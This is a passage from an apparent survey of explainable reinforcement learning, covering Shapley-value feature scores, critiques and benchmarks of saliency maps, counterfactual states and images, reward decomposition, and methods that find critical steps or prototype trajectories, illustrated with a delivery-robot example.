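They prove that, of all the policies that see only the features in $C$, this one has the smallest average squared error from the original. Other researchers fill in the missing readings from all visited states, whether or not those readings fit the known ones. For the robot, this gives ice a score of 0.48 and the battery 0.02, so the exact zero depended on the method of averaging.

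The choice matters much more when features occur together. Suppose the robot takes LONG exactly when there is ice, the battery is low on every icy day and high on every dry one, and half the days are icy. Under the matching method, either reading alone is enough to predict the action, so on an icy day each gets 0.25. A robot that responded only to the battery would get the same scores, so they can't show the developer which reading the policy uses. The other method gives ice 0.5 and the battery 0, which correctly shows that the policy uses only ice.

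Beechey and colleagues still prefer the matching method. They argue that the alternative gives results with no clear meaning, because it queries the policy on combinations of feature values that may not form a valid state. This is a good objection when the combination is impossible, such as a chess board with two white kings. It is weaker for the robot, because ice with a full battery is rare but possible, and it is the case that worries the developer. The matching method shows which readings carry information about the action, while the alternative shows which readings the calculation uses.

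Computing exact values requires $v$ for every subset of features, and 20 features have over a million subsets. In practice, researchers estimate the values by sampling.

### Actions, returns and predictions

Beechey and colleagues also separate three things that earlier work on Shapley values often mixed up. *Behaviour* is the probability of an action. An *outcome* is the return the agent later receives. A *prediction* is an estimate of that return, which may come from the agent's own value network.

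For behaviour, the calculation is the one above. For outcomes, $v(C)$ is the expected return if the agent acts with only the features in $C$ whenever it visits this state, and with full information everywhere else. With LONG worth 6 and SHORT worth 4, the robot's expected return is 4 plus twice the probability of LONG. This rises from 4.8 with no features known to 5.8 with all of them known, and ice gets the whole gain of 1. If both routes were worth 6, ice would still score 0.5 for behaviour but 0 for outcomes, because the choice of route would not affect the return. For predictions, $v(C)$ is the average of the value estimates over the matching states, and the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

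Outcome scores and prediction scores can differ greatly, as in noughts and crosses between perfect players, where every game is a draw. When the agent has to block a line of two, the opponent's two marks get the highest outcome scores, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. All the prediction scores are zero, because the forecast is a draw in every state. Someone who applied Shapley values to the agent's value network to explain its move would wrongly conclude that nothing on the board mattered.

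When the action is a number, such as a steering angle, the probability of any exact action is generally zero. Beechey and colleagues extend the theory to policies that draw the action from a bell curve of fixed width, and divide the average action among the state's features instead. They give no worked example, because it would require estimating how often the agent visits each part of a continuous state space.

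*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) handles continuous actions differently. It splits the state space into regions and fits a linear formula for the action in each one. If the formula for steering contains 0.3 times the distance to the kerb, an extra metre adds 0.3 to the steering angle anywhere in that region. The researchers classify this as a feature-importance method, and a reader can use it to explain one action. However, the coefficients are rates of change, so they can't be read as shares of a total the way Shapley values can. The formulas also describe a surrogate model, so they explain the network only where the two agree. The researchers report that, on nine control tasks, their rules imitated the original policies more accurately than existing methods did, with smaller models.

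### From a map to a claim about the agent

Researchers often use saliency maps to support claims that go well beyond which pixels matter. When a strong Pong agent was about to return the ball, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had probably learned a precise series of moves that beat one predictable opponent. They didn't test this by changing the opponent.

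In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and collected 46 claims about agents, from 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 came with an additional experiment. Some claims seemed impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

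They then tested three such claims, using versions of Atari games that let a programmer move objects or change the score directly. Unlike a frame with blurred pixels, a frame altered this way still shows a valid game state. They made maps by blurring, by computing gradients and by masking objects.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels through the bricks. A gap in the wall was strongly highlighted, which fit the claim. But when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left, the highlighting at the gap faded, and it didn't return when they moved the ball and paddle left too. An agent with a general idea of a tunnel should treat a tunnel on the left much like one on the right.

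The second concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often highlighted. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. All four changes affected the agent's reward, typically because it died early, but the highlighting on the score hardly changed. For object masking, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were weak, from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table shows three of the four as significant.

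The third claim was that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies. With object masking, enemies close to the player were not consistently more salient than distant ones, and moving them made almost no difference to their saliency. With the blur method, closer enemies did have higher saliency in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, this relationship disappeared for four of the five. Something else that varies with distance during play probably produced it.

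Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but can't explain an agent by themselves. A map shows the effect of changing pixels, but people draw conclusions from it about concepts such as tunnels and enemies, and about what the agent does with them. Many different concepts could produce the same bright area, and people tend to pick the one they would use. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim so that it could be shown to be false (these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which produces this behaviour) and then changing the game to test it.

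Their results cast more doubt on the interpretations than on the maps. In Amidar, changing the score harmed the agent's play, so the map correctly marked the score as important, though it couldn't show how the score mattered. The Breakout map may also have been accurate, if the agent had learned something about one side of the wall and nothing about tunnels in general. The planted hints show that a map can identify a real cause when the cause is a specific set of pixels. But none of this supports the 43 claims made without an experiment. The study tested one type of agent on two games, which is enough to show that a plausible interpretation of a map can be wrong, but not how often.

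### Testing the scores themselves

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, objected that Atrey's approach still relies on people to form and check each hypothesis by eye. They instead used automatic tests to compare five methods on four games. One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network learned should then change a lot. The blur method's maps changed too little when the test randomised the output layer. They changed much more after the researchers altered the formula to count only the chosen action, which supports the criticism behind SARFA.

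A second test started from a fully corrupted frame and restored the pixels that each map ranked highest, a few at a time. If the map is right, the output for the chosen action should recover quickly. SARFA did best on the advantage, and simple black patches did best on the Q-value. But these results came from frames corrupted to black. When the frames were filled with random noise instead, maps made of random numbers beat every method on the advantage in two of the four games. Changing how the methods altered the image raised their scores on noise and lowered them on black. So a map shows how sensitive an agent is to one kind of corruption, and the person making the map has to choose a kind that is meaningful in the task.

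*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a wider benchmark that also covers states made of named readings. It compares seven methods on four games with such states and five methods on two image games. The paper's own method, TabularSHAP, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the policy and computes Shapley values for the trees. When the test replaced features with zeros and checked whether the action changed, TabularSHAP came first in seven of eight comparisons. When the test added a little noise to the features, TabularSHAP came first in one of eight and LIME came first in four. In Cart Pole, a game about balancing a pole on a cart, noise on the features that TabularSHAP ranked highest changed the output less than noise on those it ranked lowest.

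Neither test is clearly the right one. In Cart Pole, zeros describe a motionless, upright pole in the middle of the track, so replacing a reading with zero can make the state look better than it is instead of hiding the reading. Xiong and colleagues also ranked features both with and without regard to sign, and reported the better result for each method. In the image games, gradient-based methods mostly beat SARFA and the blur method, even though the blur method was introduced because simple gradient maps looked poor, so a map that looks sensible to a person may not be the one that best matches the network.

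The same team used TabularSHAP on a fighting game, *Naraka: Bladepoint*, in which the agents kept attacking twice before a special move when once would have been enough. For the second attack, the scores highlighted a feature that marked the special move as unavailable. The engineers investigated and found that, because of a programming error, the game didn't register that the character was still on the ground after an attack. After they fixed the error, the agents learned to go straight from one attack to the special move.

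## Explaining one action by alternatives and expected consequences

A feature score can show that the ice reading mattered at the fork, but not which state would have sent the robot down SHORT or what the robot gains by avoiding SHORT. The first question is answered by another state in which the policy would act differently, and the second by comparing what happens after each action. Two robots might both avoid SHORT on ice, one because of the pit and the other to save its battery. The first answer would be the same for both robots, but the second would differ.

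### The nearest state with a different action

A *counterfactual state* is close to the real state, but the policy would have acted differently in it. Saulières counts five works that produce such states, compared with 32 on saliency maps.

"Close" requires a measure of distance. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, use states made of separate readings and add up the changes:

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in N} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in C} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

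Here $N$ is the set of numerical readings and $C$ is the set of categories, such as colours, where any change counts as one unit. Two states are neighbours if they are one unit apart.

The search starts from the real state and queries the policy on each neighbour. If the action stays the same, the neighbour joins the *robustness region* and the search continues to that state's neighbours. If the action changes, the search records the state and does not continue from it. The finished region holds every state that the search can reach in single steps without the action changing. The recorded states nearest to the original are the minimal counterfactuals. The method needs no access to the network's weights, and its answers are exact because it queries the policy itself, not a surrogate. It works only if the policy always takes the same action in a given state and the readings come in discrete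 steps.

One version of the robot chooses SHORT on ice when its battery is below 5%. On an icy day with 60% charge, the nearest counterfactual is the same state without ice, at a distance of 1. If the ice stayed, the battery would have to fall to 4%, a distance of 56, to change the action. The region contains 96 icy states, with charges from 5% to 100%. If the designer had recorded the battery only as "nearly empty" or "not nearly empty", changing either the ice or the battery label would change the action at a distance of 1. The region would then shrink to a single state, although the robot would drive exactly as before. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that the results depend on how the user divides up the state.

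They tested the method on a taxi that collects and delivers a passenger on a small grid, comparing agents at three stages of training. When the taxi was already at the passenger's location, the trained agents picked the passenger up, and the region held three states that differed only in the destination, which doesn't affect whether the taxi can pick someone up. In another state, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained agent drove north, and its region contained only that state. The fully trained agent drove south, and its region covered 125 of the 500 states.

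A large region is therefore good for some actions and bad for others. The untrained agent, which tried to drive into a wall instead of picking up the passenger, had a region of nine states, compared with three for the trained agents. In a second grid game, Elashkin and Grumberg interpret a region of two states as a sign of low confidence, but the search records only which action the policy takes, not how strongly it prefers that action. A small region could also come from a precise and correct rule. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the right action in the neighbouring states.

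### Generating counterfactual images

This kind of search doesn't work for images, because changing a few pixels of a game frame rarely produces another valid frame. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, instead train a network to generate the counterfactual. An encoder compresses each frame into a short code, and a second network learns to predict the agent's action from that code. The encoder is trained to make this prediction impossible, so the code keeps the scene but loses whatever determines the action. A generator learns to reconstruct the frame from the code and the agent's action probabilities. Given the probabilities for a different action, it should produce the same scene with only the relevant parts changed.

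Simply setting the new action's probability to 100% can give unrealistic pictures, because real agents rarely produce such an output. The method therefore looks for a point near the agent's own internal representation of the frame, $z_0$, at which the new action $a'$ becomes likely:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \big\{ \lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(z,a')\big) \big\}$$

The first term keeps the point close to the original, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more probable. The generator takes the action probabilities at $z^*$ as input.

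Olson and colleagues showed 30 people two agents playing Space Invaders, a game in which a ship shoots at descending aliens. One agent couldn't see its own ship but scored about as well as the other. After watching videos, 17 people identified the faulty agent. After seeing the counterfactual images, 27 did, and 60% of the group also worked out what it couldn't see. A second group of 30 instead saw the most similar real frames, out of 25 million recorded, in which the agent took a different action. Correct answers in this group fell from 19 to 14, though a drop this size could be chance. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways, which confused people.

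However, most of the generated images don't produce the intended action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) fed such images back to five agents, which took the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time. For the two Space Invaders agents from the earlier study, the rates were 18% and 17%. The images probably helped people because the ship never moved in the faulty agent's counterfactuals, which was a good clue to what the agent ignored, whether or not the images changed its action.

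Huber and colleagues treat the problem as translating one type of image into another, like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent took and train a network to turn a frame from one group into one that resembles another group. Training favours images that look real, that a classifier assigns to the new action, and that the network can translate back into the original. The generated images produced the intended action 46% to 70% of the time. The agents normally receive the last four frames, but in these tests they received four copies of one image. The resulting lack of movement may explain some of the failures of both methods.

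Saulières reproduces a failure from Ms Pac-Man. The agent moved right, and the counterfactual was meant to show a situation in which it would move left. The method of Olson and colleagues drew the maze without Ms Pac-Man, which can't explain the choice because there is no character to move left. The newer method drew her, partly visible, on the left side of the maze. Olson and colleagues report a similar error in the submarine game Seaquest, where the generator drew two submarines although the training frames never contained more than one. A generator that has learned what frames tend to look like can still draw frames that break the rules of the game. Readers may overlook errors less obvious than a missing character, such as a ghost in a place it could never reach.

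In a second user study, Huber and colleagues asked people which objects mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. Out of three points, people scored 0.8 on average without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method's images and 1.65 with the new ones. The counterfactuals did not make people better at predicting which agent would survive longer or score more, or more satisfied with the explanations. The gain in scores may be overstated, because the researchers excluded 7 of the 30 people who saw the new images and none of the 30 who saw no counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could apply only to people who were shown them, so those who remained in the new-image group may have been more careful.

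### Requiring a state the agent could reach

Counterfactuals for classifiers often serve as advice. Someone refused a loan learns what to change in the next application, and *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* points out that unrealistic advice wastes that person's time. "If there had been no ice" has the same problem at the fork, because the robot cannot remove the ice.

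RACCER, a method by Gajcin and Dusparic, therefore considers only states that the agent could reach through some sequence of actions. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026), it prefers states that are few actions away, lie on a path the policy would probably follow, and would be reached reliably despite chance events. One version searches forward from the present, while another goes back several steps and looks for a different past, such as two extra deliveries that would have drained the battery below 5% and made the robot take SHORT.

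Elashkin and Grumberg instead allow unreachable states, so that they can test the policy in situations that ordinary runs don't produce. A customer who asks what could have made the trip go differently needs a reachable state. The developer who worries about ice with a full battery needs a state that rarely occurs, and RACCER would make it harder to find because it favors likely paths. But if a state is impossible, knowing what the policy would choose there doesn't help predict how it will behave.

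Gajcin and colleagues compared these approaches on a simulated bike-sharing system modelled on New York's. The policy takes 38 readings about five stations, such as bike counts and the weather, and sets how many bikes to move from one station to another. The reward subtracts 100 for each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike moved. They picked 100 states in which the best and worst actions differed greatly, and looked for counterfactuals with three versions of RACCER and a version of GANterfactual-RL for numerical readings.

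| Method | Time per explanation | Readings changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 1 ms | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER, forward | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER, backward | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

All four methods found an answer for 99% of the states. GANterfactual-RL is fast only after more than ten hours of training, and nearly a fifth of its states broke a basic rule, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for. RACCER's score is perfect by design, because its states come from the simulator.

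Even the tree search changed 31% of the readings, or about 12 of the 38, and when that many change at once, a reader can't tell which of them made the difference. Any change of action also counted as a counterfactual, so moving seven bikes instead of eight would qualify. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no user study, so the results show that the methods run on a fairly realistic task, but not that a bike-share operator would learn anything from the answers.

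### What one action gains over another

If designers build a reward from several parts, they can keep those parts separate in the Q-values. This is *reward decomposition*, which Milani and colleagues write as

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

where $c$ runs over the parts of the reward. The second equation holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. It requires every part to use the same policy. If the robot learned one way of driving to avoid falls and another to save time, the values from the two would not add up to the Q-value of either.

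Suppose the robot's reward has parts for reaching the goal, time and falls. At the icy fork, the Q-values of 6 and 4 might break down as follows:

| Part of the reward | LONG | SHORT | LONG minus SHORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Time | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Falls | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The last column is a *reward difference explanation*, which Qing and colleagues define as the difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state, with one entry, $\Delta_c$, for each part of the reward. LONG is worse on goal and time but better on falls, and its advantage on falls outweighs the rest.

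Three parts are easy to read, but a reward with twenty would need something shorter. A *minimal sufficient explanation* is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages:

$$\min |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

LONG's disadvantages total 2, and its advantage on falls is 4, so that advantage alone is enough to outweigh them. The explanation is "LONG, because it avoids falls".

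The answer depends on how the designer divided the reward, even though the division doesn't change the robot's values or choices. If the designer had split falls into damage to the robot, where LONG gains 2.5, and loss of the parcel, where it gains 1.5, the gain from damage alone would exceed 2. The minimal explanation would then leave out the parcel, and a customer might conclude that the robot's training had ignored it.

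Reward decomposition also doesn't show the role of the ice, but a counterfactual state can. If SHORT carries no risk of falls on dry ground, its total there is 8, which is higher than LONG's 6. Together, the two kinds of answer explain that ice creates the risk of falling and that this risk outweighs the time saved.

Saulières lists ten works that explain an action by its expected reward, and eight of them use reward decomposition. But the designer usually has to set up the decomposition before training, whereas counterfactual images need only a trained agent, which Huber and colleagues cite as an advantage. Some rewards also can't be usefully split, such as a chess program's reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise.

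### When the consequences arrive

Even a decomposed value doesn't show when outcomes are expected to happen. Suppose a fall gives a reward of −10 and the discount factor is 0.9. The −4 for falls on SHORT could come from a 40% chance of falling on the first step or a 93% chance of falling eight steps later. If someone could stop the robot remotely within five steps, they could prevent the later fall but probably not the immediate one.

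Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, recover this timing. Their method estimates the expected outcome at each future step $h$:

$$O_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\big]$$

The user chooses the outcome $o$. If $o$ is the reward, summing $\gamma^h O_h^\pi$ over $h$ gives the Q-value. If $o$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, $O_h^\pi$ is the probability that the event happens $h$ steps after the action.

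To learn these numbers, the method estimates the discounted total of the outcome up to step 0, up to step 1, and so on to a fixed limit. The expected outcome at step $h$ is the total up to step $h$ minus the total up to step $h-1$, divided by $\gamma^h$. The training data can come from a policy that explores more than the one being explained, so the method can also estimate what would follow from actions the agent never takes.

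The test case was a taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10 without refuelling. With 9 units, it would go to the petrol station first and pick up the passenger from about step 18. The comparison reveals that the policy had learned a fuel threshold for refuelling first.

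In another state, the policy drove south to pick up the passenger right away, despite about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. If it had driven east, it would have refuelled first. The estimated risk of running out was similar on both routes, but the eastern route was longer and added the cost of refuelling. A single Q-value would not have shown the size and timing of this risk. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that developers could use such results to adjust the penalty for running out of fuel.

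They also compared the estimates with exact values, which they could calculate because the environment was small and fully known. The average squared error was below 0.001 for every type of event, and they conclude that the explanations are reliable. But some individual errors were large. For actions that the policy chose, the worst error in a probability was between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event. For actions it didn't choose, the worst errors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.78, with 0.34 for running out of fuel. Such errors must be rare, given the low averages, but explaining why the taxi didn't go east depends on the estimates for unchosen actions.

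### Clips and causal chains

As Saulières describes it, the method of Amitai, Septon and colleagues (2024) shows what the agent did alongside a sequence in which it takes a different action from the same state. At the fork, one clip would show the robot taking LONG and the other would show it taking SHORT. This requires no knowledge of Q-values, but it does require a simulator or a good model of the environment.

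A single clip can mislead when outcomes depend on chance. If the robot falls on 40% of its icy trips down SHORT, six clips out of ten would show a quick, safe delivery and make LONG look like a mistake. Another method, by Saulières and colleagues, shows the best, worst and most probable futures after an action. The worst case would show the fall, but the viewer would still need the probabilities to judge whether the detour was worthwhile. Other methods change several actions and compare whole runs.

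*Action influence models* explain why an outcome follows from an action. They are causal models, or networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects, that also include the agent's actions. For the robot, one arrow might run from ice to grip, and another from grip to falls if the robot takes SHORT. To answer "Why not SHORT?", an explainer would follow the arrows from each action to the reward and compare the results. SHORT would take the robot past the pit with poor grip, making a fall likely, whereas LONG would avoid the pit. The explanation therefore includes the pit, even though it isn't one of the robot's readings.

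Saulières reports that Madumal and colleagues, who introduced these models in 2020, defined the causal structure by hand. Yu and colleagues (2023) learn it from the agent's interactions with the environment and extend the approach to continuous actions. Either way, the causal model mainly describes how the environment works. The agent may have learned to avoid SHORT without representing grip. A correct causal chain therefore shows why LONG is a good choice, but it doesn't show that the policy depends on that chain.

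### Estimates that may be wrong or unused

Explanations based on expected reward can mislead because they rely on Q-values, which are estimates that may be wrong and that the policy may not use.

If the agent acts greedily on its Q-values, they explain its choice even when they are wrong. Suppose the robot estimates the value for falls on SHORT as −4, but the true value is −1. SHORT is then worth 7, and the robot is wrong to take LONG. "Because it avoids falls" still correctly explains the choice, since the robot compared 6 for LONG with 4 for SHORT, and the falls made the difference. The explanation is wrong only about the road. A developer can find and correct this error by comparing the agent's estimates with a simulator, as with the blackjack agent that overestimated its chance of going bust.

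The objection is stronger for agents that output actions directly and use value estimates only during training, such as the bike-sharing policy. An explainer can still estimate the consequences of each action after training. Ruggeri and colleagues do this even for a taxi agent that has its own Q-values, by training separate estimators once the policy is fixed. These estimates predict what happens when the policy runs, and they can be tested in a simulator, but they don't describe a calculation that produced the action. Counterfactual states avoid this problem because they depend only on the policy's choices, but they can't show what the agent gains. The method of Olson and colleagues, for example, ignores the agent's value network.

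One reply is that training favoured the action because of its consequences, so the consequences explain it even if the policy never calculates them. This is often reasonable, but the relevant consequences are the ones the agent met during training. The robot may have fallen on SHORT many times while it still steered badly, and then stopped going there on ice. If it has since learned to steer well on other roads, it might hardly ever fall when a simulator forces it down SHORT today. The present consequences would then not explain the detour well, because the robot learned to take it from falls it would no longer have.

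## Explaining decisions through key moments and prototype trajectories

The delivery robot learned to avoid SHORT on ice by falling on particular trips. A developer who still has the recordings could show one instead of citing a reading or a Q-value. A trajectory is the record of states, actions and rewards from one run or part of a run. It can serve as an explanation in four ways, each involving a different claim.

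Suppose last Tuesday's parcel was late. Marking the step at the fork as decisive is a claim about that step. Playing the recording beside a run in which the robot takes SHORT is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Presenting Tuesday's trip as a typical icy delivery, or *prototype*, is a claim about many other trips. Saying the robot took LONG because of last winter's falls is a claim about training, and it is false if the robot would have taken LONG without those falls.

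### Predicting how a run ends

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), look for decisive steps by learning to predict an episode's final reward. They need only recorded episodes, so the policy can stay a black box. A network that reads sequences turns each state and action into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then reduces each step to one number, $f_t$. It uses similarities between steps and between whole episodes, because episodes from one agent tend to resemble each other. The prediction is a weighted sum:

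$$y = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t f_t + \epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the final reward, $T$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is noise. Steps with large weights $w_t$ count as important.

The basic version uses the same weights for every episode, so each weight is tied to a time step. If the robot reaches the fork at step 12 on one trip and at step 20 on another, no single weight corresponds to the fork on both trips. Guo and colleagues suggest also marking the steps in an episode that are highly correlated, under the model, with the important ones. They describe a second version that computes separate weights for each episode.

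A step can also predict the outcome without having decided it. In a game of Pong that the agent lost, EDGE marked the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. But if the paddle was already too far away to reach the ball when those steps began, the agent had made its mistake earlier.

Their fidelity test can catch this kind of error because it changes the agent's actions. They take the steps that a method ranks highest in an episode and find the longest unbroken stretch among them. They replay the episode up to that stretch, make the agent act at random until the stretch ends, and let the policy finish the game. If the stretch lasts $l$ steps and the final reward changes by $d$, the score is

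$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest reward change in that game. A low score is good, because it means that a short stretch had a large effect. If 5 random steps out of 100 produce half the largest change, the score is −2.3. If it takes 20 random steps to do the same damage, the score is −0.9.

EDGE had the best scores on all three games tested. The researchers then made the agents act at random at the 30 steps that were most often important in 2,000 winning episodes. In Pong, the win rate fell by 65 points for steps chosen by EDGE and by 20 to 30 for steps chosen by other methods. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a runner tries to get past a blocker, the results were much closer, at 35 points for EDGE and 29 to 34 for the others.

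The most convincing result involves a runner that kept losing to a blocker trained to fall over, which made the runner fall too. In a lost game, EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps with this behaviour. Hiding the blocker from the runner at such steps raised the runner's winning rate by 35 percentage points, compared with 9 to 25 for the other methods. This supports the claim that the runner lost because it reacted to what it saw at those steps.

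### Finding the steps where a random action does no harm

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, build the random-action test into the method itself. They train a second network, the *mask*, to decide at each step whether to keep the agent's action or replace it with a random one. The agent's policy stays fixed. The mask should randomise as many steps as it can without changing the agent's expected total reward:

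$$\min_\theta \big|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi_\theta)\big| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}[m_\theta] \ge c$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected total reward, $\pi$ is the original policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with some actions randomised. The value of $m_\theta$ is 1 when the mask randomises a step and 0 otherwise. Without the minimum share $c$, never randomising any action would solve the problem. A state's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action there.

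In Pong, the agent can move at random for a while after hitting the ball away, but not when the ball is about to reach its paddle. The mask correctly scored the moments after a hit as unimportant and those just before the ball arrives as important. For the delivery robot, the mask would probably keep the action at the icy fork, where a random choice risks a fall, and randomise some of the steps across an empty square.

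Over ten games, the masks changed the agents' total reward by 5% on average and 15% at most. StateMask also had the best fidelity scores in all ten (the paper reverses the sign of the score, so higher is better). Its lead over EDGE was largest in long, complicated games such as StarCraft II. Methods based on the agent's value estimates also did worse there. The researchers attribute this to value networks giving similar values to neighbouring states.

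Attacking the steps that StateMask picked lowered winning rates the most in all five games reported, but some margins were small. In Connect 4, the winning rate fell by 35 points, compared with 33 for EDGE. The comparison also depends heavily on the set-up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, attacking EDGE's steps lowered the winning rate by only 3 points in StateMask's paper, but the same kind of attack lowered it by 35 points in EDGE's paper. The two papers chose how many steps to attack in different ways, and they may also have used different agents.

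In a study reported in the StateMask paper, 41 people watched videos of a game in which each of four methods had marked the critical steps, then chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. For a nearly optimal agent, 71% chose StateMask, and for a weaker one, 59% did. The paper concludes that the method helps people understand the agent better, but the study measured which explanation people preferred. People may prefer an explanation that matches how they would play, even if the agent plays differently.

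The researchers acknowledge that good and bad steps can cancel out. If the mask randomises one action that helps the robot and another that harms it, the total reward may not change, and both steps will look unimportant. The scores also depend only on the state, and the training uses average reward, so they may not explain what happened in a particular run. If Tuesday's parcel was late because of an unusual queue at the bridge, the mask might still mark the fork, because the choice of action usually matters there.

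### Using key moments to retrain an agent

A developer can use key moments to improve the policy. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) restarts a partly trained agent from the critical states that a mask identifies and continues training it. StateMask had already tried this, but starting only from critical states can make the agent too specialised, so RICE mixes in ordinary starting states and adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The paper reports that this improved agents more than restarting them from randomly chosen states they had visited, which is evidence that the marked states carry useful information.

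RICE also simplifies the mask. It assumes that random actions are, on average, no better than the policy's own actions in any state, and proves that randomising steps then can't raise the expected reward. The mask can therefore simply maximise the agent's reward plus a bonus $\alpha$ for each randomised step. RICE reports about the same fidelity as StateMask, with much faster training.

The assumption is least safe for the agents that most need retraining. Suppose the robot habitually brakes hard on an icy bend, which makes it skid, and almost any other action would be better. The simplified mask gains reward by randomising that step, so it labels the robot's worst mistake as unimportant. The original mask would normally keep the action, because its objective penalises gains in reward as well as losses. The StateMask paper had tested a mask that maximises reward and found it less faithful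 for poorly trained agents.

### Comparing a run with an alternative

An explainer can create an alternative run by changing the action at one step, as in the paired clips of LONG and SHORT, or by changing the situation. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) take the second approach in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. They argue that even the most informative training recordings may show little about how an agent will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

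Their method guides the agent into a wider range of states than it has seen and then shows what it does there. For the delivery robot, a guide could drive halfway along SHORT, where ice begins, and then hand control to the trained policy. The resulting run would show what the robot does if the ice starts halfway, which is what the customer asked earlier.

In a user study, people judged how well agents would perform. The new runs helped them more than the comparison methods did on only one of the two tasks, so the benefit isn't reliable. Such runs show what the agent does, but not why it does it or how often the situation will arise. A dramatic fall halfway along SHORT may matter little if ice almost never starts there.

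*Know your Trajectory* (2025) describes a related method that answers what-if questions by matching the user's question to a state in a source environment and running a learned policy from there. The answer's accuracy depends on how good the match is. For example, a state with similar readings but a wider road could make SHORT look much safer than it is.

### Explaining by comparison with a typical case

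People often explain a decision by comparing it with a familiar case. A *prototype network* does the same, comparing the current state with a small set of stored examples, each linked to an action. It usually compares them in its internal representation, where distance reflects features the network has learned to use.

Suppose an operator picks three prototypes for the robot: one for LONG, an icy morning, and two for SHORT, a dry afternoon and an icy evening with an empty battery. Today's state is at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from them, in that order. If similarity is $1/(1+d^2)$, the prototypes score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. LONG's total of 0.5 is higher than SHORT's 0.3, so the explanation is "LONG, because today resembles that icy morning".

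*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduces the Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, which fits around any existing neural agent and forces it to use prototypes that people can understand. In a user study, PW-Nets led to better task performance than standard explanation methods or no explanation. They also improved *trust calibration*, which is how well people's trust in a system matches its reliability.

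The paper calls the agent "interpretable-by-design", although the wrapper can be added after the underlying network has been trained. The label fits when the wrapped agent controls the robot, because the comparison with prototypes then produces the action. If the original network stays in control, the wrapper is only a surrogate.

A prototype also doesn't show which features make two states similar. A person might think today resembles the icy morning because of the ice, while the network's representation might depend mainly on the low battery. *ProtoX*, a post hoc method that learns its own prototypes, deals with a related problem. It uses "scenario similarity" as well as visual similarity, so it can group states that look different but lead the agent to take the same action.

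These methods use single states as prototypes. Finding a prototype trajectory requires comparing whole runs. One way is to use a network to convert each run into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, group runs with nearby embeddings into clusters, and show the run closest to each cluster's centre. *TREX* does this with short segments of runs.

A cluster's prototype, the run at its centre, may not represent the other runs well. If a cluster holds 49 icy detours and one icy trip down SHORT with an empty battery, the prototype will almost certainly be a detour. *TREX* reports a real case in which one cluster visibly contained two or more separate groups.

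### Attributing a decision to recorded experience

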